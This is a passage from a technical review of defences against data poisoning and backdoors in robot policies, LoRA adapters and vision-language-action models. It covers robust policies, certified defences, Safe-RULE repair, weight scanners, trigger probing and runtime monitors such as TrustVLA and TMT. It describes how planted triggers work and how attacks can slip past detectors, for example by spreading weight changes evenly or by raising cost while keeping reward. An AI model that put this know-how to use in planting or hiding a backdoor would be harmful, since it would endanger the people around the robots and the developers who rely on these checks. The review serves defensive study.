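It is unclear how well these checks work against deliberate cost poisoning. Liu and colleagues recommend several of them in a survey, without evidence from a trial with falsified costs. Jiang and colleagues assume that an earlier audit has found the poison. Low and colleagues and Gelo and colleagues trained on false safety labels, but they chose the errors at random and measured how well a learner tolerated them, not whether an auditor could find them.

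### A defence that reasons about the attacker

If an audit can't find every false reward, the learner may still limit the damage. Banihashem and colleagues' defense relies on the attacker changing the rewards as little as possible. Such an attacker lowers a rival policy's score only until that policy trails the target policy by exactly ε. A rival that trails by exactly ε is therefore suspicious, because the attacker may have lowered its score.

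The defence considers every true reward function that the attack would have turned into the rewards the learner now sees. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the smallest J_R(π), over all R that the attack would turn into R′

In the one-step mug example, the true rewards were 1.0 for the safe action and 0.6 for the unsafe one, and the attacker changed them to 0.75 and 0.85. The learner sees only the false pair, which differs by exactly ε = 0.1. The true rewards must then be 0.75 + α and 0.85 − α, for some unknown α of zero or more. If the robot takes the safe action on a share q of its runs, its true average reward is

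0.75q + 0.85(1 − q) + α(2q − 1)

If q is below one half, a large α can make the average reward arbitrarily low. If q is one half, the average is 0.80 whatever α is. If q is above one half, the worst case is α = 0, which gives less than 0.80. The defence therefore has the robot take each action half the time, which earns 0.80, compared with 0.6 for the undefended robot and 1.0 for the best policy.

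Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence policy's true score is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards, which the learner can calculate. They also prove a limit on how much reward the defence policy loses compared with the best policy. In the mug example, the loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2, exactly what the limit allows when actions don't affect later situations. This limit depends on a further condition, and when that condition isn't met, some true reward functions make the defence policy worse than the attacker's target.

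The mug robot still reaches through the glasses on half its runs. This behavior gives the best guarantee on reward, but it would be a poor result for a robot that must avoid contact. The method has a single reward function and no cost budget.

The defence also depends heavily on the developer's guess at an upper limit for ε. If the limit is too low, the defence returns the attacker's target policy and gives no protection. If it is too high and nobody has attacked, the robot loses reward unnecessarily. With honest rewards of 0.75 and 0.85, for example, it would earn 0.80 instead of 0.85. An attacker who knows the limit can choose a larger ε, but the attack then has to change the rewards more. In the mug example, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the distance between the true and false rewards from about 0.35 to 0.49.

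The defence makes other demanding assumptions: the task has finitely many situations and actions, every policy keeps visiting every situation, and the attacker solves the minimum-change problem exactly. Random noise in the rewards after the attack weakens the defence by blurring the gaps of exactly ε that reveal the attack. In a simulated chain of four positions, the defence policy's true score was 0.03, compared with −0.42 for the target policy and 0.34 for the best one. Banihashem and colleagues tested nothing larger than an 18-position grid and left deep networks to future work.

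### Learning from partly corrupted data

Other methods don't assume that the attacker changes as little as possible. They rely instead on some information the attacker hasn't touched. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) needs a small set of trusted recordings. It trains a classifier to distinguish them from the rest of the dataset, then imitates the recordings that look trustworthy and gives the others less weight. In the usual form of this weighting, a recording the classifier scores at 0.9 has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and one scored at 0.1 has a weight of about 0.11.

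Because the learner imitates actions, it has no cost critic that a false zero could mislead. Dangerous recordings can still mislead the learner if they resemble the trusted ones. A trusted set with few examples near glasses might also make it neglect honest data about glasses. *dataRLsec* (2026), which builds on this method, acknowledges that clean reference data may be unavailable and that very finely modelled attacks could defeat its defence.

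A more theoretical line of work proves bounds on how far a learner can fall short of the best possible policy when part of its data is corrupt. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) continues this work, and *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) addresses models that adapt from examples in their input without changing their weights. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that many of the earlier bounds rest on strong simplifications and compare the learner with a policy that is unattainable in practice. A developer can't easily use these bounds to calculate how far a particular robot's policy could fall short.

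### Certificates for actions and rewards

A certificate gives such a number. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) presented what they call the first certificates for offline reinforcement learning under poisoning. Their method splits the dataset into parts, assigning each recording to a part based on its own content, and trains one policy on each part. The policies then vote on every action.

Adding or removing one recording affects only one part and so changes at most one vote. Each changed vote can reduce the leading action's margin by two. The robot therefore keeps the same action after K changes if the margin is greater than 2K. Suppose 34 of 50 policies vote to brake for a pedestrian and 16 vote to continue. The margin is 18, so the robot still brakes after any eight changes. Replacing a recording counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, so the robot also still brakes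 after any four replacements.

A second kind of certificate guarantees a minimum total reward. The program works out which actions an attacker could cause at each step, follows every resulting path and takes the lowest total. This requires a fixed set of actions and a world without randomness. The number of paths also grows so quickly that, according to *Multi-level Certified Defense*, COPA could follow only 400 of 2,000 steps in the Atari game Freeway and 75 of 600 in Breakout. Wu and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't hold if the attacker changes many recordings or the training algorithm itself, which a training provider could do.

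*Multi-level Certified Defense* removes some of these limits with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to training so that no small group of records can have much effect on the result. If the total reward lies between 0 and b, the guarantee is

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−η) × (J(clean) − bδ)

Here η measures how much the poisoned records can influence the trained policy, and it rises with more poison and falls with more noise. δ is a small allowance for failure. With a clean reward of 80 out of 100, δ = 0.001 and η = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum reward is about 48.

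The method also works with continuous actions and with randomness, both of which matter for robots. In Freeway, it guaranteed that reward would fall by less than 50% with up to 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But 0.008% of the study's 976 Freeway trajectories is less than one trajectory, so the COPA figure presumably comes from a larger dataset, which makes the gap hard to interpret.

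A comparison at similar levels of clean reward is more informative. In Freeway, the policy could tolerate an average of 58.7 changed trajectories across all steps without changing its action, compared with 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the difference was small, at 7.6 compared with 6.6. The noise also reduced performance when there was no attack, from 20.1 to 16.6 in Freeway. In the simulated Half-Cheetah, the clean score fell from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on the amount of noise.

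### Whether any guarantee covers the cost budget

Neither COPA nor *Multi-level Certified Defense* certifies that a robot stays within κ. A guaranteed minimum reward does not limit contacts, so a robot that earns more by hitting glasses can easily meet it. The guarantee of unchanged actions is closer to what safety requires, but it only ensures that the robot acts as it would have after clean training, even if those actions are dangerous.

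The privacy method could probably extend to cost. The same lemma that gives a minimum for reward also gives a maximum for any quantity bounded by b, so the true cost after poisoning would be at most e^η × J_c(clean) + bδ. With a clean average of 15 contacts, a maximum of 100 and the same η and δ as before, the limit is 24.8, just within a budget of 25. The study doesn't attempt this extension, which would require the developer to add suitable noise to all of the constrained training, including the cost critic and the updates of λ.

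For simpler problems, some guarantees do cover constraints. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* adds a safety margin to each cost estimate, based on an assumed limit for the total corruption. For example, if an attacker could have erased 500 contacts over 100 trips, the average might be 5 contacts per trip too low, so a cautious learner would treat a measured average of 15 as up to 20. Assuming too much corruption keeps the margin valid but makes it wider. The method counts how often the learner takes each action in each situation, which isn't practical for a robot with a camera. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* studies an even simpler setting, in which choices don't affect later situations.

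### How Safe-RULE repairs a policy

The simplest remedy for a policy trained on poisoned data is to delete those data and train again. To save time, Jiang and colleagues' Safe-RULE modifies the existing policy instead. It requires the poisoned policy, its critics, the clean records to keep and the poisoned records to forget. It then makes 5,000 updates, compared with a million in the original training.

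On clean records, the critics train as usual. On poisoned records, Safe-RULE ignores the recorded rewards and costs and uses two other losses:

- reward critic: softplus(Q_r − Q̄_r), where Q̄_r is a moderate reward taken from the clean data
- cost critic: softplus(κ + σ − Q_c), where σ is a small safety margin

The function softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is close to x when x is large and close to zero when x is very negative. In the experiments, κ was 10 and σ was 0.5, so a predicted cost of 2 on a poisoned record gives a loss of 8.5, and a predicted cost of 15 gives a loss of 0.01. Training therefore raises low cost predictions and has little effect on those well above 10.5. It lowers high reward predictions in the same way.

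Jiang and colleagues prove that the share of poisoned records still predicted to be within budget is at most the average cost loss divided by σ. This limit is weak unless the loss is small. If every prediction is exactly 10.5, the loss is 0.69 and the limit is 139%, which rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a share of at most 10% requires a loss of 0.05, or predicted costs of around 13.5. The result also applies only to the critic's predictions and doesn't limit the robot's actual contacts.

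Safe-RULE then updates the policy, or actor. On clean records, the actor gets credit for reward only if the predicted cost is within κ, and pays a penalty above it. On poisoned records, the actor minimises

[Q_r(s, π(s)) if Q_c(s, π(s)) ≥ κ] + softplus(κ + σ − Q_c(s, π(s)))

The first part discourages high-reward actions that the critic predicts are unsafe. The second part is odd because it is smallest when the policy chooses an action with a high predicted cost.

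### Why the actor loss favours predicted danger

Jiang and colleagues say that this second part moves the policy towards actions considered unsafe in the poisoned states, and so away from the poisoned regions. But under the Max Cost attack, many of those states are close to hazards, and the repaired critic now assigns a high cost to the recorded dangerous action there. The loss can therefore favour the action that the repair should remove.

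Suppose the repaired critics give the mug robot's direct reach a cost of 11 and a reward of 3, and the careful route a cost of 2 and a reward of 7. On a poisoned record, the loss is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 for the direct reach and 8.5 for the careful route. The actor should minimise the loss, so this record pushes it towards the glasses.

Clean records of the same situation favour the careful route instead, with a loss of −7, compared with 1.3 for the direct reach. Adding the two losses with equal weight gives 1.5 for the careful route and 4.8 for the direct reach, so the combined loss still favours the careful route. If the clean data don't cover that situation, only what the network has learned from similar situations offsets the push towards danger.

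The actor loss also doesn't match the method's stated goal, which is for the *recorded* actions in the poisoned data to have a predicted cost above κ. The loss applies instead to whatever action the policy now chooses. Making the recorded action less likely would fit the goal better, and the version for COptiDICE, which has no ordinary critics, does this.

An adaptive weight may add to the problem because it is highest for a policy that looks safe. The weight starts at 0.1 and rises, to a maximum of 1, while the policy's predicted cost in the poisoned states is below 10.5. If the policy behaves carefully in those states, with a predicted cost of 2, the weight reaches its maximum after one update.

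The experiments don't isolate this part of the loss. One variant removes all the cost terms, and another leaves the critics unrepaired. Compared with the second variant, repairing the critics under Max Cost at 5% lowered the true cost in seven of 16 combinations of algorithm and task, raised it in eight and left it unchanged in one. It raised the reward in ten. In these tests, critic repair seems to have protected performance more than safety.

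### Results before and after repair

Despite this flaw, true cost fell in all 77 combinations (out of 96) that had been over budget, and 46 of those 77 ended within budget. The training on clean records probably outweighed the questionable part of the loss in most cases. All results come from simulators.

| Algorithm and setting | Cost before and after | Reward before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lag, PointGoal, 5% Max Cost | 208.0 → 8.9 | 0.0 → 9.5 |
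| CPQ, CarCircle, 15% Max Cost | 195.9 → 0.7 | 173.8 → 345.2 |
| BCQ-Lag, CarCircle, 15% Max Cost | 136.2 → 34.4 | 331.0 → 365.4 |
| COptiDICE, CarCircle, 5% Max Cost | 94.1 → 38.3 | 190.9 → 175.0 |
| BCQ-Lag, AntVelocity, 15% Max Cost | 74.2 → 10.1 | 2,898 → 1,801 |
| CPQ, PointGoal, 15% Max Cost | 42.1 → 21.9 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

A large improvement isn't necessarily a successful repair. In the third row, cost fell by three quarters but was still more than three times the car's budget of 10. The robot in the last row remained dangerous and useless. In the AntVelocity row, the repair almost met the budget but reduced the robot's reward by more than a third.

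Of the 31 combinations that stayed over budget, ten exceeded it by less than 1, which may be noise. The study reports no measure of spread, and its tables give different repaired costs (10.2, 7.6 and 3.9) for the same setting, BCQ-Lag in CarCircle with 5% Max Cost poison. Part of this variation may come from the reward reference, which the main text sets at the 30th percentile of the clean values and the appendix at the 50th.

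### Comparison with Trajdeleter and clean fine-tuning

Trajdeleter, a method that Gong and colleagues published in 2024, removes the influence of chosen recordings in two phases. The first makes the actions in those recordings look less advantageous than the policy's usual behaviour, and the second continues training until it stabilises again. The original method handles only reward, so Jiang and colleagues also built a version that accounts for cost.

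They conclude that this version still performs worse than Safe-RULE, but a count of their published results is more mixed. Each row of the table covers 24 combinations of task, attack and poisoning rate.

| Algorithm | Over budget before repair | Over budget after Safe-RULE | Over budget after cost-aware Trajdeleter | Safe-RULE earned more reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 23 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
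| BEAR-Lag | 20 | 2 | 3 | 23 |
| CPQ | 10 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 24 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 77 | 31 | 27 | 66 |

Cost-aware Trajdeleter had the lower cost in 57 of the 96 combinations and Safe-RULE in 27. With BCQ-Lag on CarCircle at 15% Max Cost poisoning, for instance, Trajdeleter brought the cost down to 25.8, compared with 34.4 for Safe-RULE. Safe-RULE generally did better on reward, and some of Trajdeleter's low costs come from robots that hardly do their task, especially with BEAR-Lag and CPQ. With COptiDICE, though, Trajdeleter did better on both cost and reward.

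For BCQ-Lag in PointGoal under Min Reward, the original Trajdeleter and Safe-RULE have identical costs and rewards at both poisoning rates, which could be a copying error.

An even simpler repair is to fine-tune the poisoned policy on the clean records alone. Jiang and colleagues argue that this isn't guaranteed to remove the planted behaviour, and report that Safe-RULE outperformed it under Max Cost. They show the results only as bars without values, so it is uncertain how much better Safe-RULE did.

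The reported times may exaggerate how much time repair saves. With CPQ, Safe-RULE took 5.5 to 9.2 minutes, fine-tuning took 3.6 to 7.0, and retraining from scratch took 132 to 276. But the retrained policies had ten times as many training steps as the poisoned ones. If the times are for those longer runs, retraining for the original number of steps would take about 13 to 28 minutes. For networks this small, a developer who knows which records to delete may as well retrain from scratch. Repair would save much more time with a large robot model, but the study didn't test one.

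### When the list of poisoned records is wrong

Every repair result above depends on perfectly separating clean data from poisoned data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Safe-RULE can't directly remove the influence of unidentified poison, and they didn't test it with an imperfect list of poisoned data.

A real detector would miss some poisoned records and flag some honest ones. Suppose 50,000 of a million records are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. The forget set then has 45,000 poisoned records and 47,500 honest ones, so more than half of it is good data. Safe-RULE would train the cost critic to treat the actions in those honest records as dangerous, which could make the robot too cautious. The 5,000 poisoned records left in the clean set would keep training the critic to assign no cost to hazards.

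A developer who can recalculate the true costs could instead correct the labels and keep the recordings. A run through the glasses, labelled with its real contacts, is useful training data for a cost critic. Safe-RULE discards that data and pushes every poisoned record above the same threshold, including harmless steps from the Min Reward attack. Even with corrected labels, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag might still copy some of the dangerous runs. Jiang and colleagues didn't include relabelling in their comparisons.

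## Detecting malicious adapters and planted behaviour

A developer who downloads an adapter usually can't audit its training labels, because the uploader kept the data. The developer can still inspect the file, test the model with the adapter installed, and watch the robot while it works. Later checks reveal more of the robot's real behaviour but leave less time to prevent harm.

### What hashes and signatures prove

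A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes a single weight in an adapter, the hash changes, and nobody has a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore check whether a downloaded adapter is identical to the publisher's file by comparing its hash with the one the publisher lists.

A publisher can digitally sign the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone who held the key approved exactly this file, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe. An attacker can sign a malicious adapter with their own key, and an honest company can sign a model that it unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

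Signatures and hashes expose files altered after publication. Once researchers have identified a malicious adapter, an operator can also search a fleet of robots for its hash and examine other files signed with the same key.

Merging an adapter into its base model produces a new file with a new hash. A developer who has the original base model can subtract its weights from the merged ones to recover the adapter's correction ΔW, apart from rounding errors. If the uploader also trained other weights, the difference includes those changes too.

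### Reading an adapter's weights

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026) presents a detector that examines the adapter's weight change, ΔW, without running the model. The detector relies on the idea that a backdoor links one cue to one response. A single strong direction in ΔW can carry that link, whereas an ordinary skill tends to spread over several directions.

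Any ΔW of rank r splits into r independent directions. The strength of each is called a singular value, written σ₁ for the strongest down to σᵣ for the weakest. For each matrix, the detector computes five statistics:

- the strongest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the update, √(Σσⱼ²)
- the strongest direction's share, σ₁ / Σσⱼ
- the entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ with pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ, which is high when the strengths are even
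- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

In an invented example, one rank-4 update has strengths 3, 3, 2 and 2, and another has strengths 7, 1, 1 and 1. The strongest direction's share is 0.3 in the first update, and the entropy is 1.37. In the second, the share is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.94, so the second looks more like a backdoor.

The attention part of a language model determines which earlier words matter and what information to take from them. It uses four weight matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections. Five statistics for each matrix give a signature of 20 numbers. A logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

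Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each regression on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. None of the language models controlled a robot.

No single statistic worked well for every model family. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Kurtosis alone had an average AUC of 0.98 for Llama but only 0.79 for Gemma, where entropy did better. The overall size of the update separated the adapters poorly in all three families, with AUCs of about 0.6.

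In some adapters, the planted output was visible in the weights. The researchers converted the strongest direction of one Llama matrix into a ranked list of words. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the attacker's output word ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20, so a person reading these lists would usually miss the weaker backdoors.

### What zero errors can establish

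The detector made no errors on 300 new adapters, 50 benign and 50 poisoned from each of three families. The audit formula from the previous section shows that zero false alarms on 50 benign adapters rules out a false-alarm rate above 5.8% with 95% confidence. The same limit applies to the rate of missed backdoors. Pooling the three families lowers both limits to 2.0%, but only if their three detectors have the same error rates.

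If malicious adapters are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 adapter in 1,000 is malicious, and a scanner flags 99% of malicious adapters and 1% of benign ones. In a collection of 100,000 adapters, it flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 benign ones, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are correct.

The test on one family doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of a scanner's alarms would be correct, even if it detected every malicious adapter. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. Confirming a rate that low would require testing 2,995 benign adapters without a single false alarm.

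Running a second scanner on the flagged files removes most false alarms if the two scanners make unrelated mistakes. If the second scanner has the same error rates as the first, it would leave about 98 malicious adapters and 10 benign ones, so 91% of the remaining alarms would be correct. A team that cares more about missed backdoors can instead reject a file if either scanner flags it, but this produces more false alarms. The true share of malicious adapters is unknown, and if it were 1 in 10,000, only 1% of the original scanner's alarms would be correct.

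The 300 test adapters also resembled those used for calibration, with the same two kinds of trigger, the same poisoning rates, and benign adapters from four of the eight datasets used before. The perfect score therefore applies to new adapters with familiar attacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector could try to spread the malicious change more evenly, but they did not test this.

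### Detecting unfamiliar attacks

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, had earlier designed a detector to recognise attacks that were not in its training data. They built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters that covers several text attacks, five ways of training an adapter and a range of base models. They then trained a neural network to classify adapters as benign or backdoored from their weights.

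Sun and colleagues report that their detector, PEFTGuard, was 99% accurate on adapters for classifying text and 100% accurate on adapters for generating it. They also report that it recognised attacks, adapter types and ranks missing from its training. That would make it more useful than a scanner limited to two familiar triggers. However, these are the developers' own results, and independent tests on unfamiliar attacks are hard to find. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call PEFTGuard the closest earlier work but publish no direct comparison.

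A developer who needs the skill in a flagged adapter may be able to clean the adapter. Sun and colleagues tried three methods, and the best was fine-mixing, which blends the suspect weights with clean ones and then trains briefly on clean data. In a language model, it lowered attack success from 100% to 7.2% and kept 96% accuracy on normal inputs. A robot with the same result would still obey about one trigger in fourteen, which may not be safe enough for use.

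### When the base model changes

Lelle (May 2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, compared a weight test with a behavioural one and then tried both on other models. The adapters taught a language model to recognise malicious prompts, but the backdoor made it label them as harmless when the trigger was present.

Lelle's weight test used a single statistic, which measured how much the size of the update varied between the adapter's matrices after correcting for their dimensions. On 34 adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, its AUC fell to 0.65, and no other single statistic of this kind exceeded 0.70. In the larger model, the random starting values of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

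In a small Llama model, the original statistic did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.56. Four related statistics separated the adapters perfectly, but there were only six adapters. A statistic with no connection to poisoning would separate that many perfectly, in one direction or the other, at least 10% of the time.

The threshold also depended on the adapter's rank. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A developer can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate the threshold for it, but then needs a set of known clean and poisoned adapters for each combination of base model and rank. This could be a considerable burden for robot developers, since each calibration adapter requires its own training run.

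The two studies also found the signal in different places. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined only the attention matrices. Lelle found the strongest traces in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation after attention has combined it with others. Lelle then replaced activity inside the model to test which parts the backdoor depended on. Replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%, while replacing the output of an attention matrix made no meaningful difference. A scanner limited to attention might therefore miss some backdoors, though no one appears to have tested the February detector on Lelle's adapters.

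### Probing the model's behaviour

Lelle's behavioural test puts many short phrases in front of test prompts and records how often each phrase produces the kind of answer the attacker wants. One statistic measures how far the most effective phrase stands out from the others, and another averages the rate over all phrases. Suppose one of ten phrases changes 90% of the answers and the others change 2% each. That phrase stands out, even though the average is only about 11%. If all ten phrases change 60% of the answers, the average is high but no phrase stands out.

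The test perfectly separated the 34 adapters into poisoned and clean when the battery included phrases similar to the trigger. Without such phrases, it caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. The same thresholds worked on the 7-billion-parameter model and on Llama, so this test carried over to other models better than the weight test did.

The evidence for that transfer is limited. The Llama test covered four adapters, three of them poisoned. The collection for the larger model contained four clean adapters, and even if the detector cleared all four, that result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 53%.

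Probing also requires a rough guess at the trigger's form. After training on a citation of one internet standard, the smaller model responded to 96% of prompts containing other citations from the same series, but to only 17% of those containing similarly formatted citations from other organisations. In Llama, the backdoor became linked to a common word in the trigger instead. When Lelle used a different trigger made of ordinary words, the statistic for detecting one outstanding phrase failed completely.

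Tests of a VLA would need to include objects and visual patterns as well as phrases, because its trigger can arrive through the camera. Running these tests in a simulator is much faster than running them on a physical arm, but a trigger that depends on real lighting or texture may not work in simulation.

### Searching a policy for its trigger

Many reinforcement-learning policies have no adapter or public base model to compare with. A tester can instead search for an input that makes the policy misbehave. PolicyCleanse, a tool for competitive games, looks for opponent moves that are followed by a sharp drop in a suspect agent's reward. BIRD searches for the trigger by optimisation and then fine-tunes the policy to remove the backdoor.

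Such a search needs a measure of misbehaviour. *PNAct* argues that its attack is harder to detect because it raises safety cost while leaving reward intact. This is a good argument against searching for lost reward. In PointGoal, the trigger raised the policy's reward, so a search for lost reward would classify it as harmless or even helpful.

The argument doesn't rule out all trigger search, because a tester with a trustworthy contact counter could search for high cost instead. There seems to be no published test of either tool on *PNAct*'s policies, whether in its original form or changed to search for cost.

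Because the trigger is an arrangement of vases, the search would have to cover the layout of the room. Ten identical vases on a grid of 100 positions have about 17 trillion possible layouts. To avoid trying them all, a search would need some signal that it was getting closer to the trigger, and a backdoor may give none until the layout is nearly right.

Because costs vary widely between episodes, a tester would probably need about 13 episodes with a candidate layout and 13 without it before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Testing 1,000 layouts would take at least 13,000 episodes with the layouts present, and roughly 20 harmless layouts would show a difference that large by chance. The tester would have to retest every layout that did, and also run a clean policy in the same rooms, because some layouts are harder to cross safely even without any tampering.

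### Watching the inside of a VLA

If no test reveals the trigger, a monitor may still detect its effect inside the model while the robot is working. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) describes such a monitor for triggers that appear in the camera image. It needs access to the model's internal activity and some normal runs for calibration, but no examples of the trigger.

The monitor estimates uncertainty at each layer for every small part of the image:

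U = V / (E + 2V)

Here V is the number of tokens the model can output, and E is the total evidence for them in the model's activity at that point. U is close to 0.5 when there is little evidence and close to 0 when there is a lot. In an ordinary scene, U differs between a mug, the table and the background. In the backdoored models that Fu and colleagues examined, the trigger made U nearly uniform across the image in later layers. The monitor combines this with two other measures of the evidence in different layers and raises an alarm if the total exceeds its normal range.

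After an alarm, the program covers small regions of the image one at a time and recalculates the score. If covering a region brings the score back to normal, the program fills that region in from its surroundings and gives the edited image to the robot model. If covering regions of up to about 6% of the image never brings the score back to normal, the program reports a failure.

Fu and colleagues tested the monitor in LIBERO against BadVLA and the attack by Zhou and colleagues that survives clean fine-tuning. The monitor caught 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs with BadVLA and all 2,000 with the other attack, with no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs for each. The defence raised the arm's success rate in triggered runs from zero to between 84% and 98%, depending on the task set. Compressing the image or adding noise to it left both attacks fully effective.

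They also compared the monitor with a method that resets part of the weight changes from fine-tuning. This method had almost no effect on BadVLA. Against the other attack, it restored success to 77% in one task set but only 1% in another. Repairs that edit the weights may therefore work for some planted tasks but not others.

When BadVLA was tested on a physical robot arm, the trigger reduced the backdoored model's success to 1 in 30 attempts on each of two tasks. The defence raised this to 15 in 30 on the first task and 24 in 30 on the second, compared with 17 and 28 for the same model without the trigger. A clean model succeeded 26 and 30 times, so the backdoored model did noticeably worse on the first task even without the trigger.

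### Unfamiliar tasks and other attacks

A robot's camera images and movements also change when it receives a new task, and a monitor may wrongly flag the change as an attack. *TMT* (October 2026) tested this with a detector trained on normal runs of three LIBERO tasks and then applied to seven others.

The detector has two parts. The first is a neural network that learns what the model's inputs normally look like, given the previous input. It is trained to predict ε − X from a mixture of a normal input X and random noise ε. If it receives X without noise, the best prediction is −X, because the noise averages zero. The detector therefore adds X to the prediction and measures the size of the result, which should be small for familiar inputs and larger for strange ones. The second part predicts how the model's activity will change from one layer to the next. An unusually large error in either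 part raises an alarm.

The study compared this detector with ten others on OpenVLA-OFT, and the table gives five of the results. STRIP was designed for image classifiers, while ReDiffuser and FIPER come from work on unusual or failing robot behaviour. BadVLA makes the arm fail, GoBA redirects it to another goal, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper. Each cell shows the share of triggered runs caught, followed by the share of normal runs wrongly flagged.

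| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TMT* | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |

When another group tested TrustVLA on new tasks, its near-perfect result against BadVLA held up, but it was almost useless against DropVLA and GoBA. The scope stated by Fu and colleagues excludes DropVLA's trigger, which is partly text, but should cover GoBA's, which is a physical object. Unfamiliar tasks don't fully explain the failure on GoBA either, because TrustVLA caught only 19% of GoBA runs even when it had normal examples of every task. Under GoBA, the arm moves competently towards the wrong goal, so there may be less disturbance inside the model to detect.

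A detector can rank runs well and still miss most attacks if its alarm threshold is too high. On GoBA, STRIP had an AUC of 0.94, so it nearly always gave triggered runs more suspicious scores than normal ones. But it caught only 4% of the triggered runs, because the threshold had been set on the three familiar tasks and was too high for the new ones.

These figures come from the developers of one of the detectors, who also adapted the others to VLAs. They call the comparison post-hoc, which usually means choosing the analysis after seeing results. An independent test with settings fixed in advance could produce different gaps between the detectors.

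The best result also depends on an earlier detection. *TMT* chooses which layer transition its second part will monitor only after its first part has flagged a triggered run on a familiar task and a further check has confirmed it. The second part then makes most of the detections on new tasks. Against DropVLA, it caught 73.6% of triggered runs on those tasks, while the first part alone caught 15.2%. A robot that first meets a trigger during an unfamiliar task may therefore have much weaker protection than the table suggests.

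False alarms are a problem here, as they are when screening adapters. If the GoBA trigger appeared in one run in 1,000, then in 100,000 runs the detector would catch about 83 of the 100 triggered runs but also stop about 8,600 normal ones, so only 1% of its alarms would be correct. The alarm may also come too late. Against DropVLA, the first alarm came on average almost six action requests after the trigger appeared, and by then the arm might already have dropped whatever it was holding.

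In a physical test of GoBA on a WidowX arm, the detector and RND, a much simpler novelty test from 2018, both caught every triggered run on two unfamiliar tasks with no false alarms. The result shows that detection on hardware is possible, but not that the new detector is better than RND.

*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor with a known trigger. A frozen copy of the compromised model produces actions for scenes without the trigger, and a second copy learns to produce the same actions whether or not the trigger is present. In simulation, the success rate with the trigger rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and the rate without it changed by at most about two percentage points. The method doesn't need a separate clean model, but the developer has to know the trigger well enough to create matching scenes with and without it.

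### Checking commands before the robot moves

When a language model sends commands to a robot, the developer can also intervene before the robot acts. Xie and Wei-Kocsis put a second language model between their backdoored one and the robot's control program. The second model judged whether each proposed command agreed with the user's instruction. If it did, the robot moved. Otherwise, the system blocked the command and issued a warning.

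The checker cut attack success from about 83% to about 20%, and the robot carried out ordinary instructions about as well as before. These figures, like those for the attack itself, don't separate results in the simulator from results on the physical car. The checker also raised the response time from less than 1 second to 8 or 9 seconds. In the paper's sample commands, each movement lasts one second, so a robot that checked each step of a longer route this way would stand still about 90% of the time.

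A smaller checker would be faster, but models with about 3 billion parameters gave inconsistent judgements in early trials, so the researchers used one with 8 billion. For a robot with so few movements, ordinary code could probably compare a simple request such as "forward" with the proposed speeds almost instantly. That wouldn't work for an instruction like "tidy the table", where many commands could be correct.

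The checker tests whether the command matches the user's words, not whether the command is safe. If a user says "move forward" while a child is standing in front of the robot, a forward command still passes. The checker also has to stay independent of the attack, because someone who installed the same malicious adapter on both models might disable the defence along with the robot's normal behaviour.

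### Filters that don't use the learned cost

A safety filter can prevent some harm without detecting the backdoor. It sits between the policy and the motors and applies a fixed rule to every action. The July 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues lists several types, including shields that allow only actions from a formally safe set and control barrier functions, which limit each movement so that the robot cannot leave a safe region.

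A simple filter for a wheeled robot could use its stopping distance:

d = vt + v² / (2a)

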